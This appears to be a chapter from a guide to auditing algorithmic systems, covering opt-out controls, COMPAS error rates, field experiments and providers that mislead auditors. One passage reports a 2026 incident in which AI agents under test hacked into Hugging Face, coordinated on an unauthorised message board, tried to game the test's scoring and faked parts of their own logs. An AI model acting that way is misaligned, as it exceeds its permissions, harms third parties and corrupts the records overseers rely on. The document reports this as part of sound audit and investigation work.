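The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. They called a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 24 research assistants judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs by hand, and a machine learning model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest. Mozilla used the hand-judged pairs to calculate how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the control group.

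| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Bad recommendations were fairly rare to begin with. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of the control group's recommendations were bad, or 23 in every 1,000. If the 43% reduction applied to all recommendations, the most effective button would reduce that to about 13.

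The experiment was smaller than the number of volunteers suggests, because only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each. The volunteers had also chosen to install a tool for investigating YouTube's recommendations, and Deccan Herald noted that they did not represent YouTube users in general. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the buttons might work better or worse for other people.

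The experiment also measured the effect of extra steps. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. Volunteers who had the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with about 37 times for those without it. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant. This second result is weaker evidence, because the researchers excluded people based on the behaviour they were measuring.

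YouTube objected that Mozilla had tested the buttons for something the company never promised. A spokesperson said, "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," and explained that doing so could create echo chambers. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, the company said the tools stop only a particular video or channel.

This is a reasonable objection to the main result, since a person who blocks one news channel hasn't necessarily asked to see less news. Mozilla accepted that pressing a button once might not justify suppressing a topic for good. But its data can also be used to test the narrower promise that the button stops recommendations from the blocked channel. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the "Don't recommend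 channel" group. The button therefore removed roughly three-quarters of the recommendations it was supposed to remove. Some of the rest may have appeared because people went back to a blocked channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

These results describe YouTube in early 2022, so an auditor who wants to know how its buttons work today has to run the test again.

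### Newer tests of personalised feeds

A recent experiment on TikTok found a much stronger effect. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built up an account's interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history into new accounts so that they all started with the same past. In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The researchers could not distinguish the last figure from the share shown to accounts with no built-up interest in cooking.

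These results don't show that TikTok's button is several times better than YouTube's, because the TikTok accounts pressed it on every cooking video they identified, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected only a few videos each. TikTok users may also have trouble finding the button, which appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the effect lasted. In 15 longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again. In 11 runs, TikTok showed them significantly more of it than it showed matching accounts that kept skipping. This happened less often after accounts had used "Not interested". But watching a topic again is some evidence that a user has changed their mind. To find out whether a refusal expires by itself, an auditor needs to check the feed without watching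 or skipping anything. The researchers found a way to do this by requesting an account's next 200 videos without reporting any viewing back to TikTok.

In the European Union, users of the largest platforms have a right to refuse personalised recommendations. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that Article 38 of the Act requires these platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not use profiling, which roughly means a version that isn't personalised. Article 27(3) covers users' ability to choose and change such options. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how official auditors had checked these requirements. EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram, reported that it had inspected the service and found the option available and "directly and easily accessible". Its reports on the two platforms were nearly identical.

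EY's check covers the first two steps of the procedure, but it can't show whether the feed stops using a person's profile after she refuses. To test that, an auditor could give one account a history of football videos and another a history of gardening videos, then switch both to the non-profiled feed at the same time and in the same place. She would also run two accounts with identical histories to see how much feeds differ by chance. If the football account still gets more football than chance would explain, the platform is probably still using its history. She would then close the app and reopen it the next day to see whether the setting has changed back.

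### Refusing to be tracked

A person can also opt out through her browser. Global Privacy Control is a setting that sends every website she visits a request not to sell or share her data. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to honor this request, and from January 2027 it will require browsers to offer such a setting.

In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested whether websites comply with the opt-out signal. In August 2025 they loaded pages from 7,896 popular sites through Californian internet addresses, once without the signal and once with it. Many sites store a visitor's choice in a standard code that advertisers can read. With the signal on, 46.6% of sites using an older version of the code recorded the refusal, as did 47.2% of those using the newer one. An earlier study found 15% for the newer version in April 2024, so compliance has probably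 improved, although the samples differ.

A site can record a refusal and still send data to advertisers. The researchers therefore counted tracking pixels, invisible images that advertisers use to follow people across websites. They tried the browser signal, the sites' own consent tools, and a method that inserted opt-out codes directly. Depending on the method, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels after the refusal, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely. Another 29% to 38% loaded as many as before, or more. The researchers compared these results with only one crawl without a refusal, so ordinary variation between visits may explain some of the changes.

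The consent tools passed refusals on to advertisers more reliably than the browser signal did. But people have to use the tools on each site, whereas they set the browser signal once. Some sites now confirm receiving the signal. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) quotes the message "Global Privacy Control Applied" from the news site Ars Technica. An auditor should save such a message, but it doesn't prove that the site has stopped sharing data.

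A site that keeps sending data after a user opts out may still be acting legally. California law allows it to share data with a "service provider" whose contract forbids other uses. Aziz and Wilson could not see those contracts. An auditor who can read them may be able to tell which transfers break the law.

### Refusing use in training

A website owner who doesn't want AI companies to train on her pages usually uses robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. EU law allows companies to mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has refused in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to respect such refusals.

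Often, however, site owners did not make the choice themselves. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked about 3.4 million sites in five European countries. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic, where shop platforms and hosting companies had set 78% of the refusals by default. When a company refused on its customers' behalf, 60% to 95% of its sites had the refusal in place, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. An auditor therefore can't infer from a low refusal rate that people are happy for companies to use their work.

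Researchers can test whether crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up websites with that file and recording which crawlers visit. In one such test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven crawlers obeyed the file, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never opened it. An auditor who repeats this test should check where each visit comes from, because a crawler can use another company's name.

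She should also test each of a company's crawlers separately. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply when a user's question prompts a visit to a page. Anthropic says all three of its crawlers respect the file.

A site owner who refuses AI training may lose some readers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so an auditor should check this claim independently. She could refuse AI training on a random half of a publisher's sites and compare the number of visitors from search engines before and after.

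These tests can show only what companies collect from now on. Suppose a woman whom the housing office helped in 2023 asks it to stop using her old file for training. The scoring model's weights have already been adjusted using her file and, say, 60,000 others, and training left no separate record of hers that an auditor could look up. Deleting the file from the office's database doesn't change the weights.

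To detect the influence of the woman's file, the auditor would need to submit her old details both to the current model and to one trained without the file, then compare the scores. No such second model exists. Even if the developer trained one, removing one file in 60,000 would probably change the score less than random variation between training runs does.

The auditor can ask a language model to continue a passage from the text that someone refused to share. If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage, the developer probably trained it on that text, though perhaps on a copy from another site. If it doesn't, she learns very little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and the developer may have added a filter that blocks long quotations. Black-box tests can therefore sometimes expose a developer that broke its promise to honor refusals, but they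 can't confirm that it kept the promise.

For the housing model, the auditor can ask for the list of files used in the next training run and check that the woman's file is not on it. If the auditor can't verify that the list is complete, she should report the exclusion as the developer's claim.

### Refusing a decision by AI

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that let people opt out when a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions about them, including those about housing, jobs, loans, education and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision.

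The rules cover businesses, so they wouldn't apply to a city housing office even in California. The auditor instead tests the office's own promise that applicants can ask for a human. Under the fifth claim in her register, the office fails if fewer than 95% of those who ask get a decision made by a person, or if their median wait is more than a day longer.

To test this, she writes 60 pairs of applications, half of them urgent. The two applications in each pair have the same facts, and a coin toss decides which one asks for a human. She spreads the requests over every route the office offers, then measures how long the office takes to tell each applicant whether they have priority. Comparing real applicants who asked for a human with those who didn't wouldn't work, because people with complicated cases are probably more likely to ask, and their cases would take longer anyway.

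Suppose 58 of the 60 who ask get a person's decision, or 97%, which meets the first condition. The median waits are as follows.

| | Software ranks the application | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 2 days | 9 days |
| Less urgent cases | 6 days | 9 days |
| All cases | 4 days | 9 days |

Asking for a human adds five days to the median wait, so the claim fails. The delay is worst for people in the most danger, because the office handles requests for a human in the order they arrive. An urgent applicant who refuses the software waits a week longer if it would have ranked her correctly, but she may be better off waiting for a person if it would have ranked her too low. She can't know in advance whether it would rank her correctly.

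People read more slowly than software does, as the office may reply, but the auditor can find out how much of the nine days is spent reading. If a caseworker needs 40 minutes to read a file that has spent eight days in a tray, the office could shorten the wait by checking new requests each morning for signs of danger.

She should also make sure that the caseworker can't see the software's score. In the override test, staff who saw a false score failed to correct most of the errors, so an applicant who asks for a human might still get the software's decision.

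The delay may also discourage people from asking. Suppose only 2% of real applicants ask for a human, and the office concludes that the rest trust the software. The auditor shows a mock version of the form to 200 people like the office's applicants. Half read that a human decision takes about as long as the software's, and half that it takes five days longer. If 30 people in the first group ask for a human and only 8 in the second do, the low number of requests is due more to the wait than to trust in the software.

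## Measuring effects on people and society

The housing auditor has found that the software ranks families without a shelter record too low, and that caseworkers miss most of its errors. She still doesn't know whether anyone is worse off because the office uses it. Scores, rankings and rejection letters are outputs, while an effect is a difference the system makes to someone's life, such as a family meeting a caseworker before its eviction instead of after. An impact ratio compares outputs across groups, so it can reveal unequal treatment but not what happened to anyone afterwards.

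The quality of an AI system's outputs doesn't always predict whether they help or harm people. A family that the software ranks too low may get help anyway because a caseworker remembers them. A family at the top may get a call within a day and still lose their home because the city has no vacant flats. Even a ranking with serious faults may be better than the paper queue it replaced.

To measure an effect, the auditor therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. For any one household,

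effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the household's outcome with the system and Y(0) is its outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, so she has to estimate the missing one, usually from other households.

### Outcome records and the COMPAS dispute

The cheapest design is to match the system's outputs to records of what later happened to the same people, as the health-care study did with patients' illnesses. The most famous example concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used its scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

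In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared those scores with later arrests. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. They checked 400 cases and found that about 4% of the matches were wrong. They had enough follow-up to compare error rates for 7,214 people, most of them Black or White.

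| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who were rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company used the comparison in the third row to argue that a higher-risk rating was about as likely to be right for a Black defendant as for a White one.

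Both sides could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that gets rearrested. PPV is the share of people rated higher risk who get rearrested, which Northpointe wanted to be equal across groups. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica compared. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, the equation would give an FPR of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. A developer can't equalise PPV, FPR and FNR across groups with different rearrest rates unless the tool makes no mistakes.

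Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates also differed at a higher one. The remaining disagreement was about which comparison matters, and the data can't settle that. A judge may care most that the same rating means the same risk, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

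Chouldechova also showed how error rates could affect sentences. If a court added six months to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about 1.3 months longer on average than White defendants who would not be (6 × 0.214). If judges ignored the scores, the same error rates would have no effect on sentences. The published dispute was about the accuracy of the predictions. Measuring the effect of COMPAS on defendants would have required comparing judges' decisions with and without it.

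An arrest is only a proxy for a crime. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the 51% and 39% partly measure policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reported an important error in the datasets ProPublica built to study rearrest within two years. He could find it because ProPublica had published its data, which is a good reason for auditors to publish theirs where privacy allows.

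In the housing office a high score brings help, so missing a household in danger is the more harmful error. If urgent need is more common among applicants with little English, the same arithmetic applies, and the auditor should decide which figure has to be equal across groups before she looks at the records. She chooses to count how many of the neediest households the office reaches within 48 hours.

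### Introducing a system in stages

Organisations often introduce a system in some places before others, which gives the auditor a comparison group. Suppose the housing office started using the software in the city's northern districts a year before the southern ones. Experienced caseworkers read applications made before and after the change in both halves of the city, and pick the neediest fifth without seeing any scores. The auditor then looks up how many of those households the office reached within 48 hours.

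| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, where the office used the system | 42% | 47% | +5 points |
| South, where it did not | 41% | 49% | +8 points |

The office could truthfully announce that it now reaches more of the neediest households in the districts with the software. But the south improved by more without it, perhaps because the city hired caseworkers everywhere. If the north had improved as much as the south, it would have reached 50%. It reached 47%, so the estimated effect of the system is

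(47 − 42) − (49 − 41) = −3 points

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which says that without the system, the share would have changed by the same amount in both halves of the city:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | north] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | south]

where E is the average over households. The two halves can start at different levels, as they do here. What matters is that nothing except the software pushed them apart during the year.

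The auditor can't prove this, because nobody saw the north without the software that year, but she can look at the years before it arrived. If the two shares had risen and fallen together for five years, the assumption is more believable. If the north had already been falling behind by three points a year, the software may have had no effect. She should also ask why the office started in the north. A manager who chose the districts with the longest delays may have picked places that were about to improve or get worse anyway.

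Two other problems are easy to overlook. The halves may affect each other, for instance if managers lent southern caseworkers to the north while staff there learned the software. The web form also arrived with the software, so different people may have applied. If the form put off the families who are hardest to reach, the northern share would look better because those families were no longer counted.

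The estimate is also uncertain. The city has about 2,000 of these households a year, or roughly 1,000 in each half. Even if caseworkers judged every application, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to +3 points, and it would be wider once the auditor allowed for households in one district sharing the same caseworkers. She can tell the council that she found no sign in the records of the improvement the office claims for the software, and that a large improvement is unlikely if the trends were parallel, but she can't say that the software made things worse.

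If the south later gets the software too, she should be careful about using the north as its comparison group. The effect in the north may still be growing as staff get used to the system, which would distort the estimate for the south.

### A field experiment on a social media feed

The office could have made the northern and southern districts more comparable by choosing at random which ones went first. With enough districts, random selection would make the two groups similar on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. A randomised field experiment applies this idea to people or places in their ordinary surroundings.

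Running such an experiment on social media used to require the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) found a way to test effects on X without the company's help. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the details.

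The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 of them finished the study. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of those participants saw at the start.

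For three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it altered the feeds of the people whom the researchers had randomly assigned to treatment:

- In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed. Exposure to them fell by 91% compared with the control group.
- In the other, with 529 people, it moved extra flagged posts up, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party before and after the experiment, on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer afterwards (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party.

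The researchers also put short surveys in the feed. While scrolling, people who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but there was no clear difference in emotions when the study ended. The researchers also found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked things. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed nothing from anyone's feed.

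The design gives strong evidence that moving these posts changed how people felt, though both intervals come close to zero. It gives weaker evidence about most users of X, because everyone in the study identified with a party, used X in a desktop browser, and had a feed with at least 5% political content. The researchers measured feelings the day after the study ended, so their results don't show how long the change lasted.

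The experiment was also narrower than a test of whether X's algorithm polarises people. It compared X's feed with the same feed after the researchers had moved certain posts. But Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which compared the usual feed with a chronological one and found no evidence that the change affected polarisation. An auditor who reports an effect should say what she compared the system with, because "the effect of the algorithm" could mean the result of either comparison.

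### Reconstructing an incident

After a single serious failure, an auditor may have no comparison group and no time to run an experiment. The auditor then uses records to find out what happened, in what order, and which step would have changed the result if it had gone differently.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. They were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they had to work with during six days at OpenAI's offices:

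- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a message board they had set up without permission
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with the reasoning the agents had written along the way
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Files chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board without taking part in the intrusion. After the investigators noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts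 of many transcripts were missing.

An auditor who reads logs usually assumes that the system being audited hasn't altered them. In this case, some agents had experimented with faking parts of their own records, and the investigators found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

There was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also running some of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them deliberately.

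From this evidence, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They identified the two models that ran nearly all of the agents. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

Their conclusions about causes are more tentative. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that couldn't be done as instructed, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks may be like that. Such tasks plausibly explain the cheating, but confirming this would require running the agents again with only solvable tasks. METR also thought OpenAI's usual filters, which were switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The agreed scope didn't include checking this or reviewing OpenAI's plans to prevent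 a repeat. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

The housing auditor can reconstruct a much smaller case, in which a woman hiding from a violent partner waited three weeks. The logs contain her application, her score and the version of the software that scored it. The auditor resubmits the application to that version with one change, stating the violence plainly instead of hinting at it, and it clears the cut-off. She also checks the staff rota, because if every caseworker was off sick that week, the woman might have waited just as long with a higher score. The auditor can learn from a single case like this how the system fails, but needs the other designs to learn how often.

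### Who can get the data

Most outside auditors depend on what the provider will share, but ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws. Piccardi and colleagues did not have access to all of X's posts, so they took the extra posts they showed people from other participants' feeds.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study risks to society in the EU a legal route to data from the largest platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways to get this data. Researchers who meet certain criteria can ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts. For internal data, they need official vetting first.

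This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the rules described in the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) came into force. According to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025), the route covers data on how recommendation systems work. *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), from the law firm RPC, lists effects on mental health and risks to minors among the subjects covered.

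Internal records could make the designs in this section much easier to use. If a platform changed its feed in Spain three months before it did in Portugal, a vetted researcher with access to those records could treat the change as a staggered introduction. But she would still be studying the platform's decisions after the fact, because a right to data wouldn't allow her to run experiments.

Many auditors won't qualify for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Polish regulator UKE explains in *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* that researchers must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties. A consultancy would fail that test, and a newsroom like ProPublica probably would too. Those who qualify may still struggle, as *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that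 significant legal, technical and organisational barriers remained in December 2025.

Article 40 doesn't apply in the housing auditor's case because a city office isn't a large platform. She has to rely on public records law, the office's cooperation, and any terms about logs in the contract with the developer.

### Slow, spread-out and unrecorded harms

Some harms take longer to appear than an audit lasts. If families accept flats far from work and give them up within months, the 48-hour figures will still look good even though the families are back in shelters. The auditor can set a date for a second check, record the starting figures now, and get the office to agree to keep the tenancy records until then. She also needs a comparison group that lasts. Once the southern districts get the software, no part of the city is without it, and an effect that takes three years to develop becomes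 very hard to separate from other changes. If the council wants to know about slow effects, it has to keep some districts on the old system for longer, which is hard to justify if the new one seems to be helping.

Other harms are spread so thinly that no one complains about them. If 10,000 people apply each year and the web form takes each of them 15 minutes longer than the paper one, they lose 2,500 hours a year in total. An auditor will find this only if she times people filling in both forms.

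Small effects on many people can also add up in ways that an experiment on individuals won't detect. Piccardi and colleagues changed the feeds of a few hundred people, while everyone else's feed on X stayed the same. If X demoted hostile posts for all its users, politicians might stop writing them, and the effect on each reader could be larger than two degrees, but it could be smaller if politicians found other ways to provoke people. To measure that, a researcher would have to randomise whole communities, such as cities, and few platforms are likely to agree.

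The hardest harms to measure are those that nobody records, such as the harm to a family that gave up on filling in a form. Analyzing the data of the office that handles the form won't reveal these harms, so the auditor has to find the people affected some other way.

One method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, compares two incomplete lists. Suppose that in one month 160 households in urgent need applied to the office, and a charity working at night shelters and car parks met 100 such households. Forty appear on both lists. The office's list therefore contains 40% of the households that the charity met. If it also contains 40% of all households in urgent need, the total is

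160 × 100 / 40 = 400

and about 240 of them never applied. If the auditor has figures from before the web form, she can check whether that number has grown.

The estimate assumes that households on one list are no more or less likely than others to be on the other list. This is doubtful here, because the charity may help people fill in the form, and people who avoid officials may also avoid charity workers. Both would make the lists overlap more than the estimate assumes, so the true number of households that never applied is probably higher than 240.

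## What outside audits cannot detect

Outcome data won't show a harm that nobody recorded. Tests of the system can also miss a fault if they don't cover the conditions that trigger it, if the provider gives auditors different results from everyone else, or if the model behaves differently when something indicates that it is being tested. In each case, the housing auditor gets clean results from a system that fails real families.

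### Rare and untested conditions

Say the language model confuses two dates whenever an application mentions both an eviction and a discharge from hospital, and the family scores far too low. One application in 2,000 mentions both, which makes five families a year. If the auditor submits 300 applications that resemble the office's usual mix, the chance that at least one contains the combination is

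1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

She will probably find nothing. By the rule of three, she would need about 6,000 applications for a 95% chance of including one.

An auditor can prove misconduct with a single example, but proving there is none would require testing every possible input, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* If the housing form had 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be more than a million possible combinations of answers, not counting anything applicants typed.

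If a model is simple, an auditor may be able to predict all its answers from a few well-chosen tests. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of five facts, the auditor can work out the weights from a handful of applications and then calculate every other score. Godinot and colleagues proved that this doesn't work for models flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. In their set-up, the provider may replace the model after the audit, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked. A flexible model can keep those answers and change all the others. No way of choosing questions then gives a better guarantee about differences between groups than choosing them at random.

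That worst case assumes a provider who is trying to mislead. An auditor looking for an honest mistake can do much better than random sampling. If a caseworker tells her that hospital dates confuse the software, she can write ten applications with two dates and probably find the fault the same afternoon. Interviews and complaints are therefore a good way to find rare faults, but only ones that somebody has already half noticed.

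### A provider that treats auditors differently

The best-known example of a product that behaved differently in tests is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this, because the cars would have passed each time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

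AI providers also often know when they are being audited, because regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used and deleted the advertisements those searches would find, which cost less than checking advertisements systematically. Facebook has also given researchers data that contained errors, and it changed its recommendation algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, but neither proves that it intended to deceive.

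An auditor who has only one interface, supplied by the provider, can't detect this kind of manipulation at all. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. ("Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair.) The proof has four steps:

1. The auditor sends a set of queries and applies a measure that the provider knows, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8.
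2. If the real system meets the measure, the provider returns its real answers.
3. If the real system falls short, the provider has a reason to return other answers that meet the measure. Where such answers exist, they are all the auditor sees, and she passes the system.
4. Where no such answers exist, every provider would fail on those queries, so the audit could never have cleared anyone.

In the housing case, imagine that the office gives the auditor a special login for her paired test of fluent and clumsy English. The same 300 pairs would get these results:

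| How the applications arrive | Pairs in which only the fluent version clears |
|---|---|
| Through the auditor's login | 4 (1.3%) |
| Through the public web form | 45 (15%) |

The auditor sees only the first row, so the claim that the same facts get the same treatment easily passes her test. Sending another 3,000 pairs through her login would make her estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate for a system that no applicant uses.

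A provider can change an audit's verdict by giving a few false answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated that in an audit with 200 people in each of two groups, a provider could hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two of the 400 answers, and ten points by changing 20.

### Four defences and what they cost

Researchers caught Volkswagen by using a second source of evidence that the company didn't control. The housing auditor could do something similar with letters, perhaps collected by a tenants' union, that told real applicants whether they cleared the cut-off. With the applicants' permission, she would submit the facts from their applications through her login and count how often the answer differs from the letter.

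Even an honest office would produce some mismatches, because people keep incomplete copies of what they sent. Let q be the share of honest mismatches and γ the share of answers that the office falsifies for auditors. In the model by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, a comparison then produces a mismatch with probability

γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

If q is 5%, an honest office would produce about 5 mismatches in 100 comparisons, and would produce 10 or more only about 3% of the time. If the office falsifies 10% of its answers, the expected number rises to 14, and the auditor has about a 91% chance of seeing 10 or more.

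The researchers tried this on a public dataset, using a method that guessed gender from names and was right 94.2% of the time. When they made 750 queries and checked 127 of them against the second source, they detected the manipulation 70% of the time. They also proved that the auditor must not get q from the provider, who could exaggerate the number of honest mismatches and hide falsified answers among them. For the housing auditor, the main work is collecting the letters, and she can check only the kinds of applicants who send her one.

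An auditor who can't get real decisions can use her own knowledge of what the right answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that she collect a set of cases with known correct answers and flag a provider whose answers differ from them too much. The idea is that a provider has to give some wrong answers to make an unfair system look fair. The auditor has to keep her cases private, because the paper proves that a provider who knows which answers she would find plausible can always choose a set that is both plausible and fair.

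This defence would probably fail in the housing case. If the office used the auditor's login only to correct the errors that clumsy English causes, the answers she saw would agree with experienced caseworkers better than the real system's do, and she would conclude that the office was honest and its software accurate. She would notice if the office instead promoted less urgent applications from a neglected district, because the caseworkers would disagree with the results.

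The newest defence, which Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues published in August 2026, hides the auditor's questions. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an item from a database without revealing which item. For the housing office it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the office agree on a pool of 2,000 applications.
2. The office runs all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, which would expose any later change.
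3. The auditor retrieves 400 of the answers. The office can't tell which ones.
4. She includes a few applications whose real outcomes she knows from elsewhere. A single wrong answer among these reveals the manipulation.

If the office falsifies a share f of the pool and can't recognise the known cases, an auditor with k known cases will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 5% falsified and 20 known cases, the probability is about 64%. Because the office doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify more of them to be confident of passing. In a simulation with ProPublica's COMPAS data, an auditor with 50 known cases caught a provider that was hiding racial differences 68% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90% of the time with hidden questions. A provider that falsified fewer answers would be harder to catch, but more likely to fail the fairness test.

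Hiding the questions is a weak defence when one group is small. In a dataset of hate speech where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, an auditor with 50 known cases caught the provider only 1.5% of the time in an ordinary audit and 2.8% of the time with hidden questions. Retrieval takes about a tenth of a second from a one-gigabyte database, but the provider has to cooperate and answer every question in the pool. It also knows what the pool contains, so it can still falsify answers throughout. A good result is weak evidence about applications unlike those in the pool.

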